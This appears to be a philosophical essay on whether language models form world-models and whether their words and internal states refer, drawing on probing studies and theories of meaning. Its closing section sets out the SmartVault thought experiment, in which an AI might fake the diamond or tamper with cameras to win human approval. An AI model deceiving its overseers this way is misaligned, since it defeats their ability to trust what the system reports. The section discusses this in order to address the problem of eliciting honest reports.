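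The network seems to find legal moves using both its representation of the board and shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, it often finds the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board first becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses shortcuts, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. But interventions on the board representation still worked in these positions, with 0.11 mistakes per case.

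The finding also holds in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They reported that an unsupervised method recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, and that the models had learned similar features of it.

### Places and dates in language models

Othello-GPT learned one small game. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the actual world in the Llama 2 language models, which had learned only from text. They gave the models names of places, people, artworks and news headlines, and trained linear probes to predict each one's coordinates or date. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for. They also scored each prediction by the share of other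 items' predictions that fell closer to the true answer. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Data (largest model, 70 billion parameters) | Items | R² | Closer items, ordinary test | Closer items, whole block left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 12.1% | 18.8% |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 26.2% | 43.3% |
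| Deaths of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 18.2% | 20.0% |

The last column addresses an objection that Gurnee and Tegmark raised themselves. Suppose the model stores only which country each place is in. A probe could learn to add 46 degrees of latitude for anything marked as French and 36 for anything marked as Japanese. It would then place most towns fairly accurately, but the map would be in the probe and not in the model. Such a probe would have no learned value for a country missing from its training data, so Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries, states or decades in turn.

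The probes did worse on the missing places but still much better than chance, except in New York City, where they were close to chance. They tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the models themselves encode location, but note that the models could still be using some other hierarchy of regions that doesn't follow national borders.

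Their probes don't show that the models use this information. However, in the smallest model, they found a single neuron whose activation followed the release dates of artworks. Fixing this activation at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book appeared. So the model uses something related to dates, but this isn't evidence that it uses a map to work out, for instance, how far apart two cities are.

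*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reanalyzed the same data with a probe that can find curves and curved surfaces in the activations, whereas a linear probe can find only straight directions. This gives a fuller description of how a model encodes dates and places. Testing whether the model uses the shape of the curve would require moving the activations along it and seeing what changes.

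### Tracking a hidden process

Another group began by working out mathematically what an ideal predictor would have to keep track of, and then looked for it in a network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated their data with small machines that move between hidden states and emit a token each time. In their terminology, a belief state is a probability distribution over those hidden states, and an ideal observer revises it after every token. If η(*i*) is the probability of state *i*, then after the token *x* the probability of state *j* is

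η′(*j*) = Σ η(*i*) × P(*x*, *j* | *i*) / P(*x*),

where the sum covers every state *i*.

One of their machines cycles through three states, emitting a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who has seen no digits gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is a 1, it came from either the second state, which always emits a 1, or the third, which emits a 1 half the time. The second state is therefore twice as likely, so the probability that the next digit will be random is 2/3. The table shows three other points in the observer's progress.

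| Digits so far | Next is a fixed 0 | Next is a fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance the next digit is 1 | Chance the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

All three give the same prediction for the next digit, but not for the one after that. A predictor that stored only its next prediction would soon lose accuracy, so training on the next token alone can still favour a network that distinguishes these cases.

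Shai and colleagues first used a machine whose belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the trained network's 64 activations reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre, so the method does not produce the fractal from just any data. In a second process, many of the 36 belief states shared the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's states matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

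These results still come from probes. Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test whether the network uses the distributions to do this kind of updating. Their machines also had at most five hidden states.

The geometry shows what the network must distinguish to predict the digits, but not which hidden machine it is tracking. Infinitely many machines can produce exactly the same sequences, and Shai and colleagues expect a network to encode belief states for the smallest of them. If a larger machine had produced the same digits, training would have given the network the same activations.

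### A street map that doesn't fit together

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the clearest warning about probes in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They studied worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, and argued that next-token accuracy is a poor test of whether a network has learned such a world.

Imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. A program that ignores the board and chooses a column at random will nearly always make a legal move, since the proportion of positions with no full column is

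(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%.

Vafa and colleagues used two stricter tests. If two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, some continuations are valid after only one of the sequences, and the network should allow those after that sequence but not the other, however long they are.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street in their data. The transformers predicted a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Their activations also seemed to encode the taxi's current position. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the predictions, it included nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. The transformers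 also began to fail when the taxi had to make a detour.

A probe can find a taxi's location from a network's internal states even if the network treats two routes to the same corner as leading to different places. So good information about each location does not guarantee a coherent map of how the locations connect.

An Othello network trained on random games does well on these tests, while one trained on championship games does badly. This may be because random games reach a much wider variety of positions. The difference suggests that Li and colleagues' result depends partly on the kind of data they used.

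### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts the paths of planets learns the physics behind them. They simulated many solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer on the coordinates of the planets and their suns. The transformer predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't been trained on.

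Next, they trained it a little further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A network that had acquired Newtonian mechanics should have generalised from these examples to something like Newton's law, on which the force between two bodies is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. Instead, its predictions were poor. A search for the formula that best described them produced a nonsensical law, and different parts of the data produced different laws.

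They used a similar method on Othello. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on a few labelled examples, and looked at the labels it gave to new sequences of moves. A network that tracks the board should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same position, and often different labels to sequences that lead to different positions. The networks tended instead to give the same label to positions with the same legal next moves.

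The interventions on Othello-GPT and the tests by Vafa and colleagues measure different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict. An intervention shows what the network uses to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues measured what a network learns most easily when trained on a new task. A network could use the position of every disc to find legal moves, yet learn a new label more easily when the label depends only on the set of legal moves. Networks that did better on these tests also did better at new tasks that depended on the state of the world, so the tests have practical value. But they do not directly measure what a network's states represented during the original task.

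The failure with gravity also does not show that the network had no states about planets. Kepler predicted where Mars would be without knowing the law of gravitation, and his thoughts were still about Mars. But the result does count against the stronger claim that accurate prediction is enough to give a network the concepts that explain what it predicts. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that forces failed to emerge even in a transformer the size of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on 20 billion tokens of this kind. The reason was still unclear, so the paper made it the central question.

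Training on prediction can produce internal states that carry detailed information about things the network never receives directly, and the network trained on Othello uses those states. Training can also produce a patchwork of rules that makes excellent predictions but doesn't match the world as a whole. We can't tell which has happened from success at the training task. These networks are small or several years old, so their failures don't establish limits on current systems.

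### Applying the philosophical conditions

Goldstein and Levinstein use results like these to argue that large language models have internal states that represent the world. They argue that the models meet the condition set by each of the main philosophical theories of representation.

The first condition is that a state should carry information about what it represents. Successful probes show that this condition is met, but it is a weak one. The position on an Othello board depends only on the moves, so

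I(activations; board) ≤ I(activations; moves).

So if a state is about whatever it carries the most information about, this state is about the moves, just as the state in the door example would be about the light at the sensor rather than the door.

The second condition is that the state should affect what the system does. Othello-GPT meets it. When experimenters edit the state to represent a board that no legal game can reach, the network's predictions follow that board rather than the moves it received, which helps with the distance problem. Such edits also make clear what it means for a state to be wrong. If an experimenter changes one disc from "yours" to "mine", the state no longer matches the game in the transcript, and the network predicts moves that are illegal in that game.

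Fodor also thought that representations should interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a network that learned to add numbers as one adds hours on a clock. It first memorised its training examples, but later developed a general method that treats numbers as angles on a circle. At least in this case, that answers the charge that networks only memorise. It is harder to establish that networks reason about the physical world, and Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello are rather like a grammar.

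Some of the evidence about structure comes from experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick with GPT-3, which learned only from text. After seeing a few examples that matched shades of red to numerical colour codes, it could give suitable codes for blues. It could also learn what "left" and "right" meant in a small grid, even when the experimenters had rotated the grid. GPT-3 must already have had some of the relations among these words, since the examples did not supply them.

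However, Shea's condition for structural representation requires later processing to rely on the relation itself. The colour experiment is some evidence that the model meets this condition, because it had to generalise from reds to blues. The probes of places are weaker evidence. A model could look up each city's latitude without comparing it with another's, much as bees follow one dance without comparing it with others.

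Structure also leaves several interpretations open, as Goldstein and Levinstein accept. If you rotate an Othello board 180 degrees, the starting position looks the same and every legal game becomes another legal game. We could therefore interpret each of the network's states as being about the opposite square, and each move token as naming the opposite square, without making any prediction wrong. A computer generated the random games, so there was no physical board to settle the question. "C5" names one square and not the opposite one because of a convention among people who write down Othello games.

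The last condition is selection. Training keeps the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, that reduce prediction errors. Training changes weights in a chosen direction, whereas mutations are random, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this difference doesn't affect whether the result has a function. That seems right, because function on Millikan's method depends on why something was preserved, not how it first arose. Training selects the weights and not the momentary activations, but a new activation can get its content from the weights that produce it, just as a new bee dance gets its content from the mechanism that produces the dance.

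In Othello-GPT, the later layers are the consumer of the internal board state, and their function is to give high probabilities to legal moves. They did this successfully in training because the state matched the board, so a "mine" state means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. This account works neatly for Othello because legal moves depend only on the position and the rules, whereas what people write depends on much more than the facts.

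### Is fit to text the wrong standard for belief?

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives an argument that even a network with a detailed world-model might have no beliefs. The argument starts from the fact that different kinds of state have different standards of correctness. If you believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant and you are not, something is wrong with your belief, but nothing is wrong if you only imagine it. The standard for beliefs is truth, and a state that isn't subject to that standard is not a belief.

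Before any further training, a language model has been optimised only to match the probabilities of the next token in its training text. Its internal states are therefore defective when they contribute to the wrong probabilities, and falsity alone does not make them defective. A world-model may be the best way to predict the text, but a simpler, inaccurate world-model that predicted it better would be doing exactly what training selected it to do. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the language model's states would not be beliefs even if they happened to be true.

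The two standards can certainly conflict. Suppose that 60% of the sentences in the training text that name Australia's capital say "Sydney" and 40% say "Canberra". Training penalises a model by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the word that came next. A model that matches the text, with 60% for Sydney, has an average penalty of

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits.

A model that gives 95% to the right answer has an average penalty of

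−0.6 log₂ 0.05 − 0.4 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 2.62 bits.

Training would therefore push the second model towards the common mistake.

But this is a fact about the model's output, and its internal states may have had other functions. Articles about embassies, elections and parliament depend on where the capital is. A state that matched the real capital would help the model predict all of them, while another state could track how often writers name the wrong city. Training would then have preserved the first state because it was accurate, even though the model's final prediction in some sentences was "Sydney". In reply to people who call language models "stochastic parrots", Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that representing the world may be a means of predicting the next word.

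Hofweber and colleagues can answer that accuracy is still only a means, so the state would not be defective if it were false but useful. But accuracy is only a means for animals too. Natural selection favoured beavers that survived, even if many of their alarms were false. If a state's standard of correctness comes only from the final end it serves, then no state that natural selection produced has truth as its standard. It seems better to distinguish that end from what a particular part did to help achieve it, as we do when we say that a heart's function is to pump blood.

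A defender of the argument could say that human beliefs are held to an additional standard, because people criticise one another for believing false things and change their minds as a result. A model trained only to predict text does differ from people in this way. But if belief required such practices, animals without them would have no beliefs, which many people would find hard to accept.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a network's states are about nothing. Hofweber and colleagues grant that the states represent the world, and imagining a restaurant is still about a restaurant. The argument threatens reference only when combined with a theory that selection determines content. On such a theory, if training preserved a state only because it matched what people write about the capital, the state would be about their writing, and it would be correct when it led to "Sydney".

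Hofweber and colleagues think that some language models may have beliefs. Developers usually train a model further by having people rate its answers, and the ratings can reward truthfulness. This training may then select the model's internal states for contributing to true answers, which would make truth the standard for those states, as it is for beliefs.

This reply is hard to reconcile with their original argument. Raters reward answers they think are true, so if they think Australia's capital is Sydney, the model will earn a higher reward for saying so. The reasoning originally applied to text would make the raters' approval the standard, with truth only a means to it. If truth can still be the standard because matching the facts is how the states usually earn approval, then it could also have been the standard for some states that training on text produced. Rewards from automatic checks,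 such as whether a sum is correct, avoid the raters' mistakes, but only for questions that a program can check.

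## Whether a language model's words refer

If you photocopy a page from a biography of Shakespeare, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy refers to the poet. But the photocopier doesn't refer to anyone, and nothing inside it is about him. We can therefore ask three separate questions about a language model: whether the words it produces refer to things, whether the model itself refers to things by producing them, and whether its internal states refer to things. The experiments on the board game Othello and on maps in trained networks concern only the internal states.

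A word can also refer more precisely than the internal state that produces it. Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms, although he had the same concept of elms and of beeches.

### The octopus

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on a conversation between two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) explain in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that the octopus has trouble when it must work out which object is a coconut. It has seen the word only among other words, and it doesn't know what those refer to either. Bender and Koller concluded that a model trained only on text can't acquire meanings, however well it predicts.

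Stevan Harnad had made a similar point in 1990 about older AI programs, which manipulated symbols according to rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more words.

To show that a model's words don't refer, the octopus argument needs three premises:

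1. The model receives only form, meaning sequences of symbols.
2. Form alone does not determine what the symbols refer to.
3. A model's words refer only if the model has learned what they refer to.

The permuted doors are a good reason to accept the second premise. The third premise goes beyond Bender and Koller's argument. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) note in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that Bender and Koller meant the octopus to show what a system could learn from form, and did not directly consider whether such a system could produce meaningful language.

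### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen reject the third premise. In their example, a logic student named Luke reads that the mathematician Giuseppe Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, and texts this to a friend. That sentence is all he has read about Peano. The claim is false, because Gödel proved the theorem, but it is still about Peano, so Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano. Some ants at a picnic happen to form the same sentence in the sand, but their pattern is not about anyone.

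Luke has never met Peano, has no substantive true beliefs about him and could not tell him from Gödel. He differs from the ants because his use of the name leads back to Peano through other people's use of it, as in Kripke's causal account of names. Luke might not even know what name Peano's contemporaries used for him. If they had called both Peano and Gödel "Georg Kreisel", and later generations had renamed them, Luke would still be referring to Peano.

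Suppose a language model is trained on the sentence Luke read and produces one like it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the training text is more than bare form, because each "Peano" in it has a history that connects it to Peano. That history can determine what the word refers to even if the model cannot discover it, as with the twin robots' registers. They conclude that a model's lack of contact with the things it writes about is no reason to think its words don't refer, but they don't claim to have proved that the words do.

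### What the chain requires

Mandelkern and Linzen think the crucial question is whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the way that connects its words to their history. They think it looks more like Luke than like the ants, because it takes part in conversations in fairly ordinary ways. This is weak evidence, since the ants' pattern also looked like language, although ants would not sustain that resemblance for a whole conversation.

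Perhaps a member of the community must also draw some of the usual inferences, for instance that an elm is a tree. Language models should meet this requirement easily, because they learn how words are connected to each other.

Kripke's account also requires speakers to have certain intentions, and this requirement is harder to meet. In its more plausible version, speakers must intend a word to refer to whatever its history in the community determines. If they instead had to intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, Luke would be referring to Gödel. The intention can be implicit, since small children have it without ever thinking about reference or communities. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even this implicit intention. Someone might argue that it requires consciousness, or goals of one's own, and that models lack these.

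*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that language models lack the intentions their words would need in order to refer. The same word can refer to different things on different occasions, so something has to determine which is meant, and in people it is the speaker's intention. On this argument, if a model writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi", no intention settles whether the kiwi is a fruit or a bird. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the surrounding text usually shows which is meant, and that in the language model BERT, the internal vectors for an ambiguous word cluster by sense.

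The surrounding text can mislead, though. If a zookeeper mentions a kiwi in an email about fruit, and means the bird, the word refers to the bird. The text is evidence of what the zookeeper means but doesn't determine it. The model's vectors are a better substitute for an intention than the surrounding text is, because they help cause what the model writes next. But if they determine which kiwi the sentence is about, what the word refers to depends partly on the model's internal states, not just on its history.

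Mandelkern and Linzen also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to send messages, including "Get me out of here!" and the usual mistake about Peano. Most people would presumably agree that he refers to Peano, which is a good reason to think that isolation doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy plainly has intentions, since he wants to get out, so the example doesn't show whether a system that may have no intentions can refer.

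Cappelen and Dever think theories of reference require human-like intentions because they were built around human speakers. In their main example, an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit gives a mortgage applicant a score of 550. With different training data, the same network could have learned to predict people's favourite films. It actually learned from cases that human assessors had scored, and Cappelen and Dever look for the meaning of its output in that causal history. They propose keeping the general structure of Kripke's account and dropping the parts that only a human speaker could satisfy. That would answer the objection about intentions, but it requires an argument that those parts were never essential.

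### Language models as libraries

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, look for an account on which a model's words can refer without the model having intentions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. On this view, the model's words have only derivative reference, which comes from the words people wrote. For example, if a page fell out of a book into a faulty photocopier that copied it by accident, the words on the copy would still refer.

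The difficulty is that language models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach it by comparing simpler sources of text.

| Source | Do its words refer? | Do its sentences mean anything? |
|---|---|---|
| A photocopier | Yes | Yes, because it copies whole sentences |
| A program that copies single words at random from its data | Yes | No, because any sensible sentence is an accident |
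| A program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before | Yes | Short phrases may, but longer sentences probably don't |
| A program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names | Yes | Yes, because it preserves the structure of the sentence |
| A modern language model | Yes | Yes, because it makes intelligible text out of intelligible text |

The program that replaces names might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it means something because the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original. Grammar is not enough in general, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. So Lederman and Mahowald require a model to be sensitive to whether its data are intelligible. Language models very probably pass a rough test of this, which is to produce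 intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and gibberish when trained on gibberish.

This explains how new sentences can have meaning without a mind to give it to them, and it doesn't depend on who counts as a member of a speech community. But it assumes that the model copies words from its data. The random program could copy one particular printed "Shakespeare", whereas thousands of occurrences of a name adjust a language model's weights together. If two people share the name, no single occurrence is the one the model copied, so which person the name refers to must again depend on something like the vectors for "kiwi".

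### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald then raise what they call the novel reference problem for the library view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But probably nobody in the training data ever called him that, so the name can't get its reference from earlier uses.

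In a second example, Lederman and Mahowald imagine asking a model to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and describe it using those names. Here even the things named are new. Lederman and Mahowald expect models to be able to do this, but they assume success for the sake of argument and did not test it systematically.

A defender of the library view could look for some other person whose intentions fix the reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

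- **The people who rated the model's answers during training.** Models without this training could probably do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
- **The designers.** A precise thermometer can report a temperature nobody has ever thought about, because its makers meant all its readings as temperatures. But suppose two teams build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. Lederman and Mahowald find it odd that only the chatbot's words should mean anything.
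- **The user.** The user may intend the name to refer to whoever the description fits. But if another program generated prompts at random and happened to produce this one, "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** Cappelen and Dever have proposed that what an output means depends on how readers would understand it. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the most promising reply, but a reader would understand a sentence written by the wind equally well, and the theory needs to explain why that sentence means nothing.

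The argument against the designers seems the weakest of these. The soft-drink machine moved to Panama shows that the same mechanism can mean different things in different jobs, so it may not be odd for two copies of a model to differ in this way. A defender of the library view could also deny that these new names refer, but would then have to dismiss text that appears to make perfect sense.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This would also predict how it answers further questions about her. For an interpretationist, this explanatory success is evidence that the model really has the intention, and so that the model itself refers. How strong the evidence is depends on your confidence in interpretationism. Suppose you think interpretationism is 30% likely to be true, and the examples raise the probability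 that models have intentions from 50% to 80% if it is true, but leave it at 10% if it is false. Your overall probability then rises from

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22

to

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

These figures are invented, but they show how someone can accept the argument and remain doubtful. One reason for doubt is Williams's example of the creature that only looks up its responses.

The name "Marion Starlight" could also refer to Robespierre without the model intending it to. If an internal state about Robespierre caused the model to write the name, the name could get its reference from that state. Lederman and Mahowald allow that their examples also support representational states of this more general kind. But the model may not have chosen anyone when it first wrote the name. One could check by stopping it after the first sentence and generating a hundred continuations from that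 point. If Marion turned out to be Robespierre in some and Marat in others, probably nothing had settled who she was at the start.

### Meaning as relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill think the octopus argument is wrong to assume that meaning depends on reference. "Justice" means something without referring to any particular object, and so does "perpetual motion machine", although there can't be one. People know what a postage stamp is because they know that you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver it, not because they know all the things the term applies to. A country could make stamps of glass, or stamps too small to see, or radio tags that go inside the envelope, and people who had never considered these would recognise them as stamps.

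On this theory, a concept's meaning is its conceptual role, which consists of its relations to other concepts such as payment, letters and delivery. Likewise, most people who learn that force equals mass times acceleration couldn't say what any of the three ultimately is, but the equation still means something to them because it relates the three to one another.

Whether a model has such meanings then depends on how its internal states relate to one another, which its training data alone can't settle. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model can learn conceptual roles from text because human conceptual roles produced the text, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon. The transformer that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law is a reason not to rely on this analogy. But Patel and Pavlick's experiments with colours suggest that models learn some of the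 right relations from text.

The octopus, then, lacks part of the conceptual role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like. Piantadosi and Hill compare it to people who knew nothing of water's chemistry but still had a meaningful, though incomplete, concept of water.

This is a good defence of the claim that models grasp some meanings, but a less successful account of reference. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a conceptual role, and say that having the right relations lets you determine what a concept refers to. Twin Earth is a counterexample if Putnam is right that "water" referred to different liquids on the two planets in 1750, despite having the same role on both. Piantadosi and Hill say that people revised the word's reference when they discovered water's chemical composition. Mandelkern and Linzen side with Putnam.

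Internalists, who explain meaning by what is in the speaker's head, may reply that this matters less than it seems. Noam Chomsky has argued that reference is something people do with words, not a relation between words and things. If so, we can ask only whether the model refers to Peano by using his name, not whether the printed name itself refers. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also questions the emphasis on reference, and asks what a model gains from reference if it isn't evidence that the model understands language. One answer is that without reference, a model would have nothing to be wrong about. Luke's text is false because of what Peano did and didn't prove, however well Luke understands it.

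### The vector grounding problem

Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, whereas the programs Harnad discussed used symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how these vectors could be about anything outside language, which they call the "vector grounding problem". They start from the models' internal states and the outputs those states help produce, and leave aside whether models have minds.

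Mollo and Millière distinguish referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents, from four other kinds of grounding. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) defines the other four as links to sensory or motor representations, to other words, to usage established among speakers, and to a body of knowledge. Piantadosi and Hill's conceptual roles are links of the second kind, to other words. Cojocariu agrees with Mollo and Millière that only referential grounding is relevant to the vector grounding problem, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

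The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for an internal state to be grounded. The state must have the right causal and informational relations to the thing it is about, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The second condition comes from teleosemantics. The first can be met through a long chain of people, since people write about what they see and do. Most people also know about quarks and ancient cities only through others.

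In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argued mainly from the training in which people rate a model's answers. If this training preserves an internal state because the state helps the model give true answers, the state's success depends on how the world is. Lederman and Mahowald objected that models without such training also seem to produce meaningful text. Another difficulty is that raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a blog post that followed the paper's publication, Coelho Mollo and Millière still treat training for accuracy as their most straightforward case. They add more tentatively that training to predict text may sometimes be enough, as when a model learns to track a game board.

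This account can conflict with Mandelkern and Linzen's. Suppose a small model has a single internal state for elms and beeches and writes "elm" or "beech" almost at random. On their account, its "elm" could still refer to elms, as Putnam's did. But training has not selected the state to carry information about elms in particular, so the state is at best about both kinds of tree. Both answers seem right, since one is about the model's word and the other is about its internal state. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's states may carry contents that match no human concept, because its training was so unlike a human life. The model's words could then have ordinary referents while the states that produce them were about something else.

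Wolfgang Stegemann, a commenter on the post, objected that no causal account could ever explain intentionality. He argued that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes would not produce understanding either. But Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand. The objection also seems to apply to brains, as another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, noticed when he asked how the chemicals in a skull come to mean anything.

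### Systems that see and act

Many current systems take images as well as text and act through tools, so the octopus argument's first premise, that the model receives only form, doesn't hold for them. It's less clear that this changes what their words refer to.

Kennington and Schlangen (2025), in *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?*, say it is still an open question whether language models that take images are grounded. Most of these models learn their initial vector for each word separately from any image, so the vector for "red" contains nothing about how red looks. Kennington and Schlangen favour training a separate classifier for each word on objects that people have used the word for. To find "the red box", the system multiplies each object's scores from the two classifiers. A red box that scores 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "box" gets 0.72,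 while a red ball that scores 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.09.

An octopus with classifiers like these could find the coconut. But a classifier for "water" would respond just as strongly to XYZ, and identical classifiers in the twin robots would respond to different doors. Images alone don't determine reference any more than symbols do, so the second premise still holds in a more general form. Kennington and Schlangen's worry about the initial vectors doesn't necessarily extend to later layers, which combine words with images. A state in one of those layers could be about red things even if the initial vector is not.

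Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A model trained on images may represent only patterns of pixels, which is the distance problem again, and attaching a finished language model to a robot doesn't change what its states were selected for. They think recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics are more interesting. These models learn from images, language, the robot's sense of its own position and records of its movements together, and training preserves some internal states because they help the robot act successfully. A state that helped the robot get through doorways would be about doors for the same reason that D is.

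The third premise, that a model's words refer only if it has learned what they refer to, was always the disputed one. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right to reject it, "coconut" in a text-only model's output could already refer to coconuts, and a camera would only help the model find them. If they are wrong, a model that can pick out coconuts meets the premise's requirement for "coconut" but not for "Peano", because no camera will ever show it Peano. It would have to learn about him the way Luke did.

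Tools also produce clearer cases of novel reference. Suppose an agent saves results in a new file, names it "quokka" and later writes that the figures are in quokka. No human has used that name for the file, but the agent can open the file with it. A defender of the library view can say that the name refers because people designed the file system, just as a thermometer's makers give meaning to readings they never foresaw. That reply is more plausible here than for Marion Starlight, because the file system connects the name to one particular file regardless of what anyone intends.

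It is harder to say which part of such an agent has a state about the file. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the underlying model, the temporary state of the whole system, a planning module or a loop of tool use that extends over time. If the model's weights were fixed before the file existed and do not change during the task, they can't connect the agent to that particular file. A note that the agent writes at one step and reads at another could make the connection. The writing step would then be the note's producer and the reading step its consumer, and training could have selected both steps for working together even though this note is new.

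## Reading an agent's assertions as claims about the world

Suppose the delivery robot sends text messages to a dispatcher, and one of them reads "The end door is open". The words refer to the end door by a convention that the engineers and the dispatcher share. But a message can be about the right door without telling the dispatcher anything about it. For the dispatcher to read it as a claim and learn from it, three conditions have to hold:

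1. The robot has an internal state that tracks whether the door is open.
2. The message comes from that state, through a process whose function is to report it.
3. The robot and the dispatcher match the words to the same condition of the door.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. On a shadowy afternoon, D is high even though the door is shut. The message matches D, and the dispatcher understands "open" correctly, but the message is false. With the earlier figures, if the message always copied D, only 69% of its reports of an open door would be true.

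Now suppose the robot's rangefinders are never wrong, but an engineer programs it to send "The end door is open" at nine every morning. The door usually is open at nine, so the messages are mostly true. But the robot would send them whatever its rangefinders detected, so the dispatcher could learn just as much from a clock. An engineer could detect this by directly changing the robot's internal state and checking whether the message changes.

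For the third condition, suppose an update makes the robot report any hinge angle above 5° as "open", while the dispatcher takes "open" to mean that a parcel will fit through. At 10° the robot's state is accurate and its message matches that state, but the dispatcher falsely believes a parcel will fit through.

A listener who knows that a speaker's assertions are unreliable can sometimes allow for it. If Demski's known liar says the ice is safe, the sensible response is to stay off it. But the listener is then using the words as evidence instead of reading them as a claim about the ice, and this works only for someone who already knows how the speaker came to produce them.

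### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The second condition is hard to check when a system has better information than the people it reports to. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group. They imagine the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. Nobody knows how to work all the actuators, so an AI system operates them. Its core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge which predicted footage looks good, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage that model rates highly.

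Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and adding cameras would make this harder but not impossible. But to predict what the camera will show afterwards, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. So they propose adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They call the problem of getting honest answers "eliciting latent knowledge".

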